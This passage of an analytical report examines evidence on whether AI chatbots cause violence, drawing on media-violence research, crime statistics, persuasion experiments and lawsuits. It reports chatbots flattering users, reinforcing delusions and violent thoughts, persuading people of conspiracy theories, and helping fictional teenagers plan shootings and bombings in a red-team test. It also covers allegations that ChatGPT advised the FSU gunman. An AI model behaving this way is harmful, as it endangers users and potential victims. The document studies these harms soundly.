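Observing the harm directly would be better, but catastrophes are too rare. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if researchers see no events in n trials, they can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about 3/n.

None of the 153 people in the Boston trial caused a catastrophe, which gives an upper limit of 3/153, or about 2%, on the chance that a participant would cause one. That limit is too high to be useful, since nobody thinks one novice in 50 would cause a catastrophe. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million participants. The trial would also have to include people who wanted to cause harm and had dangerous materials, which no ethical trial could allow.

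Ordinary use involves far more people, but it still gives only a loose upper limit on harm. Suppose a billion people use AI models for a year and none of them carries out a catastrophic attack. The upper limit is then three in a billion per user, or three catastrophic attacks a year across all users. The total would be the same with a million users or ten billion, because the number of users cancels out. A year without an attack therefore rules out only rates above about three attacks a year.

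A longer record gives a lower limit. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can have been. But 20 years without an attack would be compatible with an annual risk of up to 15%, and it would take about 1,000 years to bring the limit down to 0.3%. Models change much faster than that, so most of the record would come from before the current ones existed.

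Engineers face a similar problem with aircraft. Murray and colleagues cite a US rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long. Engineers can instead divide an accident into steps that happen often enough to measure, then combine their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large application of this method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors.

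The formula for expected harm does the same for attacks, and a laboratory trial can measure some of the steps. But the method works best when people can list in advance the ways something might go wrong, which Jackson and colleagues consider much harder for general-purpose AI systems. Errors also multiply, so if an estimate has five steps and each is too high by a factor of two, the result is too high by a factor of 32. Laboratory volunteers are an especially poor source of evidence about attempts, so researchers have to rely mainly on what people have done outside the laboratory.

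## What crime figures can show

Some economists have studied recorded crime instead of running laboratory experiments. If violent films and games make people violent, assaults might rise when unusually many people have just watched or played them. An assault is clearly aggression, so these studies avoid the dispute over whether noise blasts measure it. But without random assignment, it is harder to tell what caused a change in crime.

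### Violent films and weekend assaults

The leading study is Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* Between 1995 and 2004, as many as 12 million Americans went to strongly violent films on some weekends, and hardly anyone did on others. The changing supply of films created a natural experiment, meaning that something the researchers didn't control changed people's exposure to violent films for reasons that had little to do with violent crime.

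Dahl and DellaVigna estimated daily audiences from ticket revenue and used a website's violence ratings, which run from 0 to 10. They counted films rated 8 or more, such as *Hannibal*, as strongly violent, and those rated 5 to 7, such as *Spider-Man*, as mildly violent. Their crime data came from 1,781 police agencies, which recorded the date and time of each offence. The data did not include the largest cities, but covered 2,272,999 assaults, ranging from threats to attacks with weapons, over 1,563 Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

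Larger audiences for violent films were associated with fewer assaults after the researchers adjusted for the day of the year, the day of the week and holidays. When they adjusted only for the year, a million extra viewers of strongly violent films were associated with about 3% more assaults. Larger audiences for nonviolent films were also associated with more assaults, because both assaults and cinema audiences peak in summer and on holidays.

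Rain could explain that too, since it fills cinemas and reduces assaults. Dahl and DellaVigna therefore adjusted for weather and big television events. They also replaced each film's actual audience with a prediction based on its audience a week later, which a storm this Saturday would not affect. Their conclusion assumes that, after these adjustments, nothing else that influences assaults rises or falls with the audience for violent films. This assumption is plausible, and when they tested whether future audiences predicted today's assaults, they found no systematic relationship.

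| Change in assaults per million extra viewers | 6 p.m. to midnight | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly violent films | −1.3% | −1.9% |
| Mildly violent films | −1.1% | −2.1% |
| Nonviolent films (not significant) | −0.6% | −0.6% |

For strongly violent films in the evening, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.3% to −0.3%. Dahl and DellaVigna calculated that violent films prevented 997 assaults on an average weekend, or almost 52,000 a year. They found no rise in assaults on the following Monday and Tuesday or over the next three weeks, so the films had apparently not just delayed the assaults.

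Assaults fall during the evening because people watching a film are not fighting somewhere else. This can explain the whole fall only if violent people are heavily overrepresented in the audience. A million viewers are one in 300 Americans, and a trip to the cinema takes up about half the evening, so an audience with an average share of violent people would reduce assaults by only about 0.17%. The actual fall implies that violent people were about 7.6 times as common among viewers of strongly violent films as in the population. That ratio is high, but single men under 30 were already about three times as common among those viewers, and age and sex only roughly predict who is violent.

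Most viewers have left the cinema by midnight, but they may have drunk less than they otherwise would have. The fall in assaults was about 1.5 times as large for those involving alcohol or drugs as for others. It was also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could drink legally, as among those aged 17 to 20. But a survey of spending on alcohol away from home was too imprecise to confirm this explanation. Assaults were also lower when more people rented violent films, and people can drink at home, so alcohol is probably only part of the explanation.

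### How a violent film can both cause and prevent assaults

These results don't contradict the laboratory experiments. Experimenters compare watching a violent film with watching a nonviolent one, while researchers who use crime figures compare watching a violent film with whatever the audience would otherwise have done.

Suppose a million people would commit 100 assaults on an ordinary Saturday night, 50 if they all watched a comedy, and 60 if they all watched a violent film. The violence in the film causes ten assaults, but the net effect of watching it, which crime figures can measure, is 40 fewer assaults than on an ordinary night. A law that made studios tone down their films would prevent ten assaults if the audience stayed, but would lead to 40 more if the audience went back to the bars.

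Dahl and DellaVigna found some evidence of an effect like the ten extra assaults. Strongly violent films attract more young men than mildly violent ones, so they should prevent more assaults, but after midnight they prevented slightly fewer. The researchers estimated that the strong violence itself increased assaults by about a third as much as the change in activity reduced them. This estimate is uncertain (p = .08) and assumes that violent people choose films much as the young men who rate films online do. The researchers also suggest another explanation, that men may see mildly violent films with a girlfriend and strongly violent ones with drinking companions.

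A national average can also hide differences between places. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* analysed local markets separately and reports that violent films were associated with more violent crime in some markets, less in others and no significant change in the rest. Some of that variation is probably due to chance.

Neither a short experiment nor a study of weekend crime can show what years of watching violent films do to someone. The long-term effect could be harmful even if each film prevents assaults on the night people watch it.

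### Studies of game sales disagree

Games take up more time than films, so they might keep violent people occupied for longer. In *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016) compared sales of the 30 best-selling games with two national crime datasets from 2005 to 2011. They found no evidence that violent games increased crime, and the games may have reduced it.

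Their method is clearest in an earlier draft, *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime* (2011), which covered fewer years. Bad weather could affect both gaming and crime, so they used only the variation in sales that professional reviews predicted. Good reviews increase sales, and it is hard to see how else they could affect crime. But only national sales figures were available, so the team could not compare places where a game sold well with places where it didn't. The draft concluded that violent games reduce violent crime. The published paper is worded more cautiously, as the evidence warrants.

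In a study published in August 2014, Patrick Markey and colleagues compared crime with annual game sales from 1978 to 2011, monthly sales from 2007 to 2011, internet searches for tips on violent games, and the release dates of three popular violent games (Healio, 2014). Annual sales were unrelated to violent crime, even up to four years later. Aggravated assaults fell in months with higher sales or more searches, and homicides fell in the months after the three releases. Markey's explanation, in a statement from Villanova University, is that violent people may have been at home playing. The homicide result is weak, because three releases are very few and monthly sales were unrelated to homicide.

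In *Violent Video Games and Crime*, Impink, Kielty and colleagues (2020) studied games released between 2006 and 2011 and reached the opposite conclusion. In the weeks after the release of a best-selling game rated for players aged 17 and over, overall crime rose by 2% among adults and 8% among young people. It did not change after the release of best-selling games rated suitable for everyone. Crime also did not rise in counties that ban alcohol sales, and the team concluded that violent games increase crime only in combination with alcohol. However, fewer than one in 20 counties had such a ban, and they may differ from the rest in many other ways.

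It is unclear why two studies of nearly the same years disagree. One used sales volume and the other release dates, and this choice may matter as much as the choice of score does in the noise task. *Is it only a game?* (Suziedelyte, 2021) used data on individual boys, some of whom happened to be interviewed soon after a violent game came out. Those boys reported no more violence against other people than boys interviewed at other times. This makes a large effect on teenagers less likely, although the result depends on what the boys were willing to admit. Overall, the evidence that violent media reduce assaults in the short term is fairly good for films and weak for games.

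### Falling crime and peaceful countries

A more popular argument is that violent games can't be very harmful because crime has fallen while gaming has grown. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents the games industry, makes this argument in *Essential Facts About Video Games and Violence* (2019). It adds that violent games are popular in many countries with much less violent crime than the United States.

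Many things affect crime over several decades. If other causes alone would have halved violent crime, and games raised it by 5%, violent crime would still have fallen by 47.5%. The trend is therefore evidence against a catastrophic effect, but it is weak evidence about a moderate one.

Trends can also suggest the opposite conclusion. *Distinguishing Hypotheses From Hyperbole in Studies of Media Violence*, a reply to Markey and others by researchers who worry about media violence, argues that recent trends in youth gun violence match trends in gun violence in PG-13 films. It adds that such patterns can't establish a cause. The same limit applies to the industry's argument.

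Comparing countries has the same weakness. The Media Coalition's *Only a Game* cites a comparison of the world's ten largest game markets, in which countries with higher sales tended to have less crime. But countries differ in their gun laws, policing, wealth and age structure, and ten data points are too few to adjust for all of these. The industry association itself says that the availability of guns matters more than games. If so, a country with few guns could be peaceful even if games made its people somewhat more violent.

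### Natural experiments with AI models

Access to AI models also changes suddenly, which could give researchers something like the release of a violent film.

| Event | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A company launches a chatbot in some countries first | Crime in countries with and without it | Rival chatbots may already be available |
| A chatbot goes offline for several hours | The same hours on other days | Too short to reveal the effect of weeks of conversation |
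| A developer tightens its safeguards | Harm before and after the change | Attackers can switch to another model |
| A country sets a minimum age for users | People just above and just below that age | Teenagers can lie about their age |
| A country bans a chatbot | Crime there and in similar countries | Users can get round the ban |

Sudden loss of access is especially useful for estimating a model's effects. As *Beyond Code* (2025) points out, people who choose to adopt a model may already differ from others in skill or motivation, whereas users in Italy did not choose when their country's ban would cut them off from ChatGPT in 2023. That study used the ban to measure effects on software development, and researchers could do the same for assaults or fraud.

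No natural experiment on chatbots and violence seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest study concerns cybercrime. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, examined about 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from roughly a year before to a year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and tests for a departure from it:

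reports = a + b × time + c × (1 after the release, 0 before) + d × time since the release

Here c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the trend. Luu and Samuel present their results as evidence that generative AI is associated with cybercrime. But other changes in late 2022 could also affect c and d. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, which could have changed the number of scams and people's readiness to report them. ChatGPT also took months to spread, so even a large effect might not have produced a jump. A comparison with crimes that AI can't assist would make the design more convincing.

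Other researchers have counted how often criminals mention AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) reports that mentions on a forum about fraud and hacking rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. This shows that criminals, like almost everyone else, noticed AI, but not that they committed more fraud. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses a different kind of evidence, 185 accounts of harm to mental health that people volunteered, and warns that they show neither how common such harm is nor whether chatbots caused it.

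A study of a dark-web search engine suggests how researchers could test a change in safeguards. The engine changed the warnings it showed in a campaign against child sexual abuse material. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) reports that the share of people who clicked through from the warning rose at once from 8.73% to 15.67%, with no clear trend beforehand. A chatbot developer could study a new warning in the same way, or improve on the design by showing it to randomly chosen users first. But clicks are only a proxy for harm, and developers can't normally link users to police records.

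### Common assaults and rare attacks

How small an effect such studies could detect depends mainly on how common the outcome is. After Dahl and DellaVigna adjusted for season and weather, assaults were more than about 5% above or below the expected level on only 44 of 521 weekends, which implies a standard deviation of about 3%. Suppose a country with similar crime data banned all chatbots for four weeks. The average of four weekends would have a standard deviation of about 1.5%, so researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 4% change in assaults. If chatbots had been raising assaults by 10%, researchers would almost certainly detect the effect.

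A smaller effect could still matter to the people affected. If those who lost access normally committed a fifth of all assaults, a 4% change in total assaults would mean a 20% change in the number they committed.

Crime figures cannot easily show whether a change affects rare attacks. The FBI counted an average of 16.4 active-shooter incidents a year in the United States between 2007 and 2013, according to The Journalist's Resource, or about 1.3 every four weeks. Even if a ban prevented every attack for four weeks, a period that long would pass without an attack by chance about 28% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in attacks, researchers would need to compare about 26 years before the change with 26 years after it.

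Three extra mass shootings would make no visible difference to a total that combined them with ordinary assaults, because Dahl and DellaVigna's figures imply about a million assaults a year on American weekend evenings and nights. Even with ten years of data, the researchers could not detect an effect on homicide alone.

Rates of ordinary assaults and planned attacks could also move in opposite directions. Films seem to reduce ordinary assaults, and chatbots might too, by keeping people at home and sober. But someone at home with a chatbot can still plan an attack, and may use the time to do so.

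## Persuasion, personalization and vulnerable users

Crime figures cannot yet show whether chatbots make anyone more violent, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on persuasion and records of harmful conversations. A conversation might move someone towards violence more than a film or game can, for four reasons. A chatbot answers the user, so it can respond to a particular doubt. It may remember details of the user's life and draw on them. It may agree with the user for weeks. And the conversation may be about a real person whom the user could attack. There is good evidence that conversations persuade people better than fixed messages do, but much less evidence about the effects of memory, prolonged agreement and real targets.

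### What conversation adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model trying to change their minds, then rated their agreement again. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. At least a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

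Some of this advantage may arise because a nine-minute conversation can contain many more claims than 200 words. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Conversations can also change firmly held beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in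 another. In the first experiment, the effect was just as large two months later.

*Science* issued an expression of concern about this paper in 2026 because the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and the public dataset contained errors. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the main analyses from 2,190 people to 2,044 but left the average fall in belief at about 20%. *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore seems sound.

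A model can also argue for a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people about a theory they were unsure of, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective at promoting the theories. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. In the first two experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its original level.

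These experiments show that a short conversation can give someone a false belief, possibly including one that makes a group look like an enemy. But the researchers told the models what to argue. Ordinary chatbots are more likely to take up a view the user already has.

### What personal information adds

Experimenters who study personalization usually test whether a model persuades people better when it has information about them beforehand.

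Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.

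Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than those who debated a human without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 shows that the information itself raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The original paper reported this increase as significant (p = .04), but the *Author Correction* (2026) gives p = .07 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The information could therefore have made no difference, or it could have doubled the odds.

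Hackenburg's team measured the benefit of personal information much more precisely. It tried three methods, including one that gave the model the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the methods added more than one point. The whole effect of a conversation was around 8 to 10 points. This is strong evidence that personal information adds little when a model argues about politics for a few minutes. One reason may be that people reveal the most useful information during the conversation anyway.

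The 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories can't isolate the effect of personalization, because the control group talked about something unrelated. *Just the facts*, a later experiment on the same method, tested eight variations of the conversation with 1,297 people. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. The effect therefore required evidence, but the result doesn't show how much it mattered that the evidence addressed each person's own reasons.

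Memory might matter more over a longer period, since a chatbot that recalls an old humiliation can bring it up again. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model remembered nothing between sessions, received summaries of earlier conversations, or received a profile based on a questionnaire. How close people felt to the model depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

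In a pilot for this trial, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of the conversation. The team rightly changed the model's instructions to protect participants, so the trial doesn't show what memory adds when a chatbot amplifies someone's anger, which is the case that matters most for violence.

### From opinions to actions

Most of these studies measured opinions, and a stated opinion is a proxy for action, much as a noise blast in a lab experiment is a proxy for violence. Both take the participant little time or effort. Someone whose opinion changes may never attack anyone, and an attacker may have hated the victim all along.

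The best evidence on this gap comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Two experiments with 14,779 British adults tested whether talking to a model could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. People who had talked to a persuasive model were more likely to sign than people who had discussed a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

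The versions of the model that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was .05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and .18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. These correlations are imprecise, since by a standard calculation the 95% interval for the first runs from about −.5 to .55. But other results in the study support the same conclusion. Providing information was one of the best strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments on charitable giving, where changes in a model's style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

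In the petition experiments, opinions also changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. If violence worked in the same way, a chatbot would be most dangerous when talking to people who already approved of violence, and a survey of attitudes could miss the effect entirely. This is a large assumption, because signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, while an attacker risks prison or death.

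Very few experiments have measured anything closer to violence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in September 2025, days after the political activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated. A model argued against conspiracy theories about the killing. Belief fell by about 7 points, but support for political violence did not change. It averaged 12.1 out of 100 among people who had the debunking conversation and 12.0 among those who discussed something else. In the 2024 experiments, debunking also had no significant effect on people's intention to join protests in support of their theory, though few had intended to join one anyway.

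When hardly anyone supports violence, a conversation can increase support much more than it can reduce it. An experiment on incitement would therefore be easier to interpret than these experiments, but much harder to justify. As of December 2026, no randomized study seems to have tested whether a chatbot that argues for violence makes people more willing to commit it.

### Weeks of agreement about a real person

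Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with or flatter the user. Friends who hear about a grudge may eventually object, get bored or mention the other person's side. A sycophantic chatbot may do none of these things, and its approval may encourage the user to return.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people imagined being in a conflict and read a response from an AI. Sycophantic responses reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 points, from a baseline of about 5.1, and increased their belief that they were in the right by 2.08 points. People also rated the sycophantic responses as better and were more likely to say they would use the AI again. The experiment measured an effect on people, but only on their intentions in an imagined conflict after one exchange, and refusing to apologize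 is very different from committing violence.

Such agreement could be more dangerous than violence in a game because the target is real. A user who has become convinced that a former boss ruined their life has a motive and a known target, and may be reminded of the grievance whenever the boss's name comes up. There is some evidence that conversations can change attitudes towards real groups. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that debunking also improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started with unfavourable ones. A model that promoted the same theories might well have the opposite effect, though not necessarily an equally large one.

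Longer trials have mostly measured other outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomized trial that measured users' loneliness, socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Isolated users might lose contact with people who would otherwise talk them out of violence, but measuring loneliness can't establish whether that happens.

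The most detailed evidence about chatbots agreeing with users for weeks comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. A model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to be killed.

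These logs record what the users and the models wrote, but not how the models affected the users. They show that chatbots can reinforce delusions and violent thoughts in real conversations, which no simulation could prove. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose people who had been harmed and excluded logs without delusions. With only 19 people, one or two could account for most of the violent messages. The researchers also had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so it is unclear whether the chatbots were more sycophantic in these conversations than usual.

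Published rates of users in crisis cover many more people but have a similar limitation. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 70,000 and 150,000 people for every 100 million users. These rates don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the crises. A service with so many users would include many people in crisis even if it harmed nobody, and some of them may have turned to it for help. The rates do show how many people could be affected if a model responds badly.

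### Testing chatbots with violent plans

Researchers can also study harmful conversations by posing as users. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots using accounts for fictional 13-year-old boys. The 18 scenarios included planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

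Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Anthropic's Claude refused in 68% of its responses and discouraged violence in 76%, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. One DeepSeek response to an apparent attacker included the words "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

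The test is good evidence that many of the models responded badly to obvious warning signs, but it doesn't show that their responses would have made an attack more likely. The testers described information about locations and weapons as "actionable", but much of this may be easy to find on a map or a shop's website. The boys were fictional, so the test also couldn't show whether a chatbot would change how a real user felt. Encouragement, such as wishing a user a happy shooting, may matter more than the information, because a map doesn't provide it. A year later, the results may also be a poor guide to how current models behave.

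Researchers can also run longer simulations. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots for behaviour linked to delusions. It too measures the model, but aims to use more realistic conversations than ordinary tests do. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one copy of a small model played a person with traits drawn from a survey of Americans, while another copy tried to influence that person's beliefs. The researchers gave the simulated person a questionnaire every five turns. Such simulations could help identify conversations worth studying, but they measure how a model plays someone being radicalized, and real people may be easier or harder to influence.

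### What makes someone vulnerable

For estimating harm, the more useful definition of a vulnerable person is someone whose behaviour changes more than other people's after exposure. The word is often used instead for someone who is already likely to be violent. Suppose that talking to a sycophantic chatbot raises the risk of committing assault from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 among calm people, and from 20 in 1,000 to 24 in 1,000 among angry people. The angry people are at higher risk with or without the chatbot. They are also more vulnerable as measured by extra assaults, because the chatbot causes four per 1,000 among them and two per 1,000 among calm people. But their risk rises by only a fifth, while calm people's risk triples. Anyone who claims that one group is more vulnerable therefore has to say whether they mean the absolute or the relative increase in risk.

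For decades, researchers on violent media have looked for people who are especially vulnerable to it. Anderson and colleagues suggested in 2003 that some viewers, such as those who identify with aggressive characters, might react more strongly, but acknowledged that the findings were inconsistent. In a 2010 review, Patrick and Charlotte Markey argued that violent games mainly affect people who are easily upset, care little about others and act without thinking.

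More careful studies have mostly failed to find groups that are especially vulnerable to violent media. After some people speculated that violent games especially affected people with autism, Engelhardt, Mazurek and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned adults with and without autism to play a violent or nonviolent version of the same shooting game. They found strong evidence that the violence did not affect the two groups differently, and modest evidence that it did not affect either. Ferguson and Olson (2014), in *Video Game Violence Use Among "Vulnerable" Populations*, surveyed 377 children with high levels of depressive or attention-deficit symptoms. Those who played violent games were no more likely to bully others or break the law.

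These findings are reassuring about the groups in question and are a good reason not to assume that a psychiatric diagnosis makes someone vulnerable. But an ordinary experiment can easily miss even a strong effect on 1% of people, so the findings are less reassuring about rarer groups.

Another problem with applying the findings to chatbots is that two people using the same one may receive completely different outputs. In the experiment on autism, everyone in the violent condition played the same game, so it tested only whether some people reacted to that game differently. Two chatbot users who would react identically to the same words may still be affected differently if one gets advice to calm down and the other gets praise for planning revenge.

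An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 100,000 people who are furious with a colleague talk to a chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot lowers willingness to hurt the colleague by 1 point in 99,000 of them and raises it by 40 points in the other 1,000. The average falls by 0.59 points, so a trial would suggest that the chatbot makes people slightly less dangerous, even though it made 1,000 people much more dangerous.

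The persuasion experiments show roughly how much people's responses vary. In the 2024 study of conspiracy theories, the estimated fall in belief ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points across different kinds of people, so no group that the researchers could identify became more convinced. When models promoted conspiracies in the first 2026 experiment, the average shift toward believing them was 13.6 points, but 7% of people moved at least 40. Some of those large changes are probably due to chance, because people don't give exactly the same rating twice. But they show why it is worth reporting the whole distribution. Researchers can also read the conversations of the people who changed most to see what the model told them.

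### Users choose their conversations

People who are already inclined to violence may seek out conversations about it, as Ferguson argued about violent games. They may want information, approval or someone to listen. They can also keep changing their questions until the chatbot agrees, or switch to one that agrees more readily. So an attacker's conversations may be full of talk about violence even if the chatbot had no influence on them.

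Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's million users are inclined to violence, and that 1% of these 1,000 will attack someone whether or not they use the chatbot. No other users will. Of the 1,000, 300 talk to the chatbot about attacking someone. So do 999 other users, who are novelists, worried parents or people venting frustration. Three of these 1,299 people will commit an attack, compared with seven of the remaining 998,701. The attack rate is about 330 times as high among people who had such conversations, although the chatbot caused none of the attacks. The conversations are also a poor warning sign in this example, since more than 99% of the people who had them will not attack anyone.

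Selection and influence can also work together. An agreeable reply to a mildly hostile message can make the user's next message more hostile, which then draws a stronger reply. The user chose the subject, but the chatbot may still have increased the hostility. In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest. They note that such messages could encourage people to keep talking or could be a result of heavy use.

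### Separating selection from influence

An experiment could separate the two by giving only some people a choice. Researchers would recruit people in an ordinary quarrel and randomly assign half of them to a neutral chatbot. The other half would choose between that chatbot and one that takes the user's side. After two weeks, everyone would rate their hostility towards the other person from 0 to 100.

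Suppose that 30% of those with a choice pick the agreeable chatbot. Their hostility averages 40, while that of people who pick the neutral one averages 20, so the average for everyone with a choice is 26. People without a choice average 23. Random assignment makes the two halves alike, so the difference of 3 points must come from the 30% who used the agreeable chatbot:

effect on those who choose it = (average with a choice − average without a choice) ÷ share who choose it = (26 − 23) ÷ 0.3 = 10

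Without the agreeable chatbot, the people who preferred it would therefore have averaged 30. They ended up 20 points more hostile than the others, with 10 points due to selection and 10 to the chatbot's influence. This calculation assumes that having a choice doesn't itself affect hostility. The study would also need a large sample, because the estimate divides a small difference between the two halves by the small share of people who chose the agreeable chatbot. If only 3% chose it, the same 10-point effect on them would make the two halves differ by just 0.3 points.

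The result would apply to the chatbot as a whole. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation, but that identifying the effect of what happens in it requires further assumptions. If the chatbot agreed more with hostile users, comparing conversations with more and less agreement would reintroduce selection bias.

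Ethics limits the study more than statistics does. Researchers couldn't offer a chatbot that encouraged violence, and they would have to exclude anyone who seemed likely to commit it, although those are the people they most want to study. If a participant made a serious threat, the researchers would have to intervene, which would change the outcome they were measuring. Participants would also need to know beforehand that someone might read their conversations, and some would write less freely as a result.

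A developer could study people closer to those of concern by testing a safer reply instead of a more dangerous one. When users began to write about hurting a particular person, the developer could randomly give them either the usual response or a new one designed to calm them down. Users would be assigned after they had chosen the subject, so selection would be the same in both groups. This would be ethical only while experts were unsure which response was better, and the developer would have to stop as soon as one was clearly worse. The developer would also have to measure something other than what users wrote next, because someone who stops mentioning an attack may have given up the idea or may only have stopped telling the chatbot about it.

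## Whether a chatbot caused a particular attack

Experiments can show how conversations with a chatbot change people on average, but a court hearing a lawsuit over a shooting has to reach a conclusion about one person. Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether something can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in this case. Penicillin can cause a rash, for example, but a rash in a patient who took it may have come from poison ivy.

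Almost all the research on violent media concerns general causation. Even if Anderson's side had won that argument, it would not have shown that a game caused a particular murder. With chatbots, the general question is easier for instructions than for encouragement. Correct instructions can help someone who is willing to use them, so the dispute is mostly about whether they did. For encouragement, it is an open question both whether it can cause an attack and whether it caused a particular one. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little evidence of general causal links between the design of chatbots and emotional or relational harm, partly because the technology is so new. Serious violence is much rarer than such harm and therefore harder to study.

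### Three sets of allegations

*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injury or death. Three sets of allegations about violence show how different the claims can be. No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations is true.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on where and when he would find the most potential victims and on which gun and ammunition to use (Fortune, 2026). The family of one victim sued in May 2026, alleging both incitement and uplift. Gold, in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*, reports their claim that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages and that it "inflamed and encouraged"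 his delusions.

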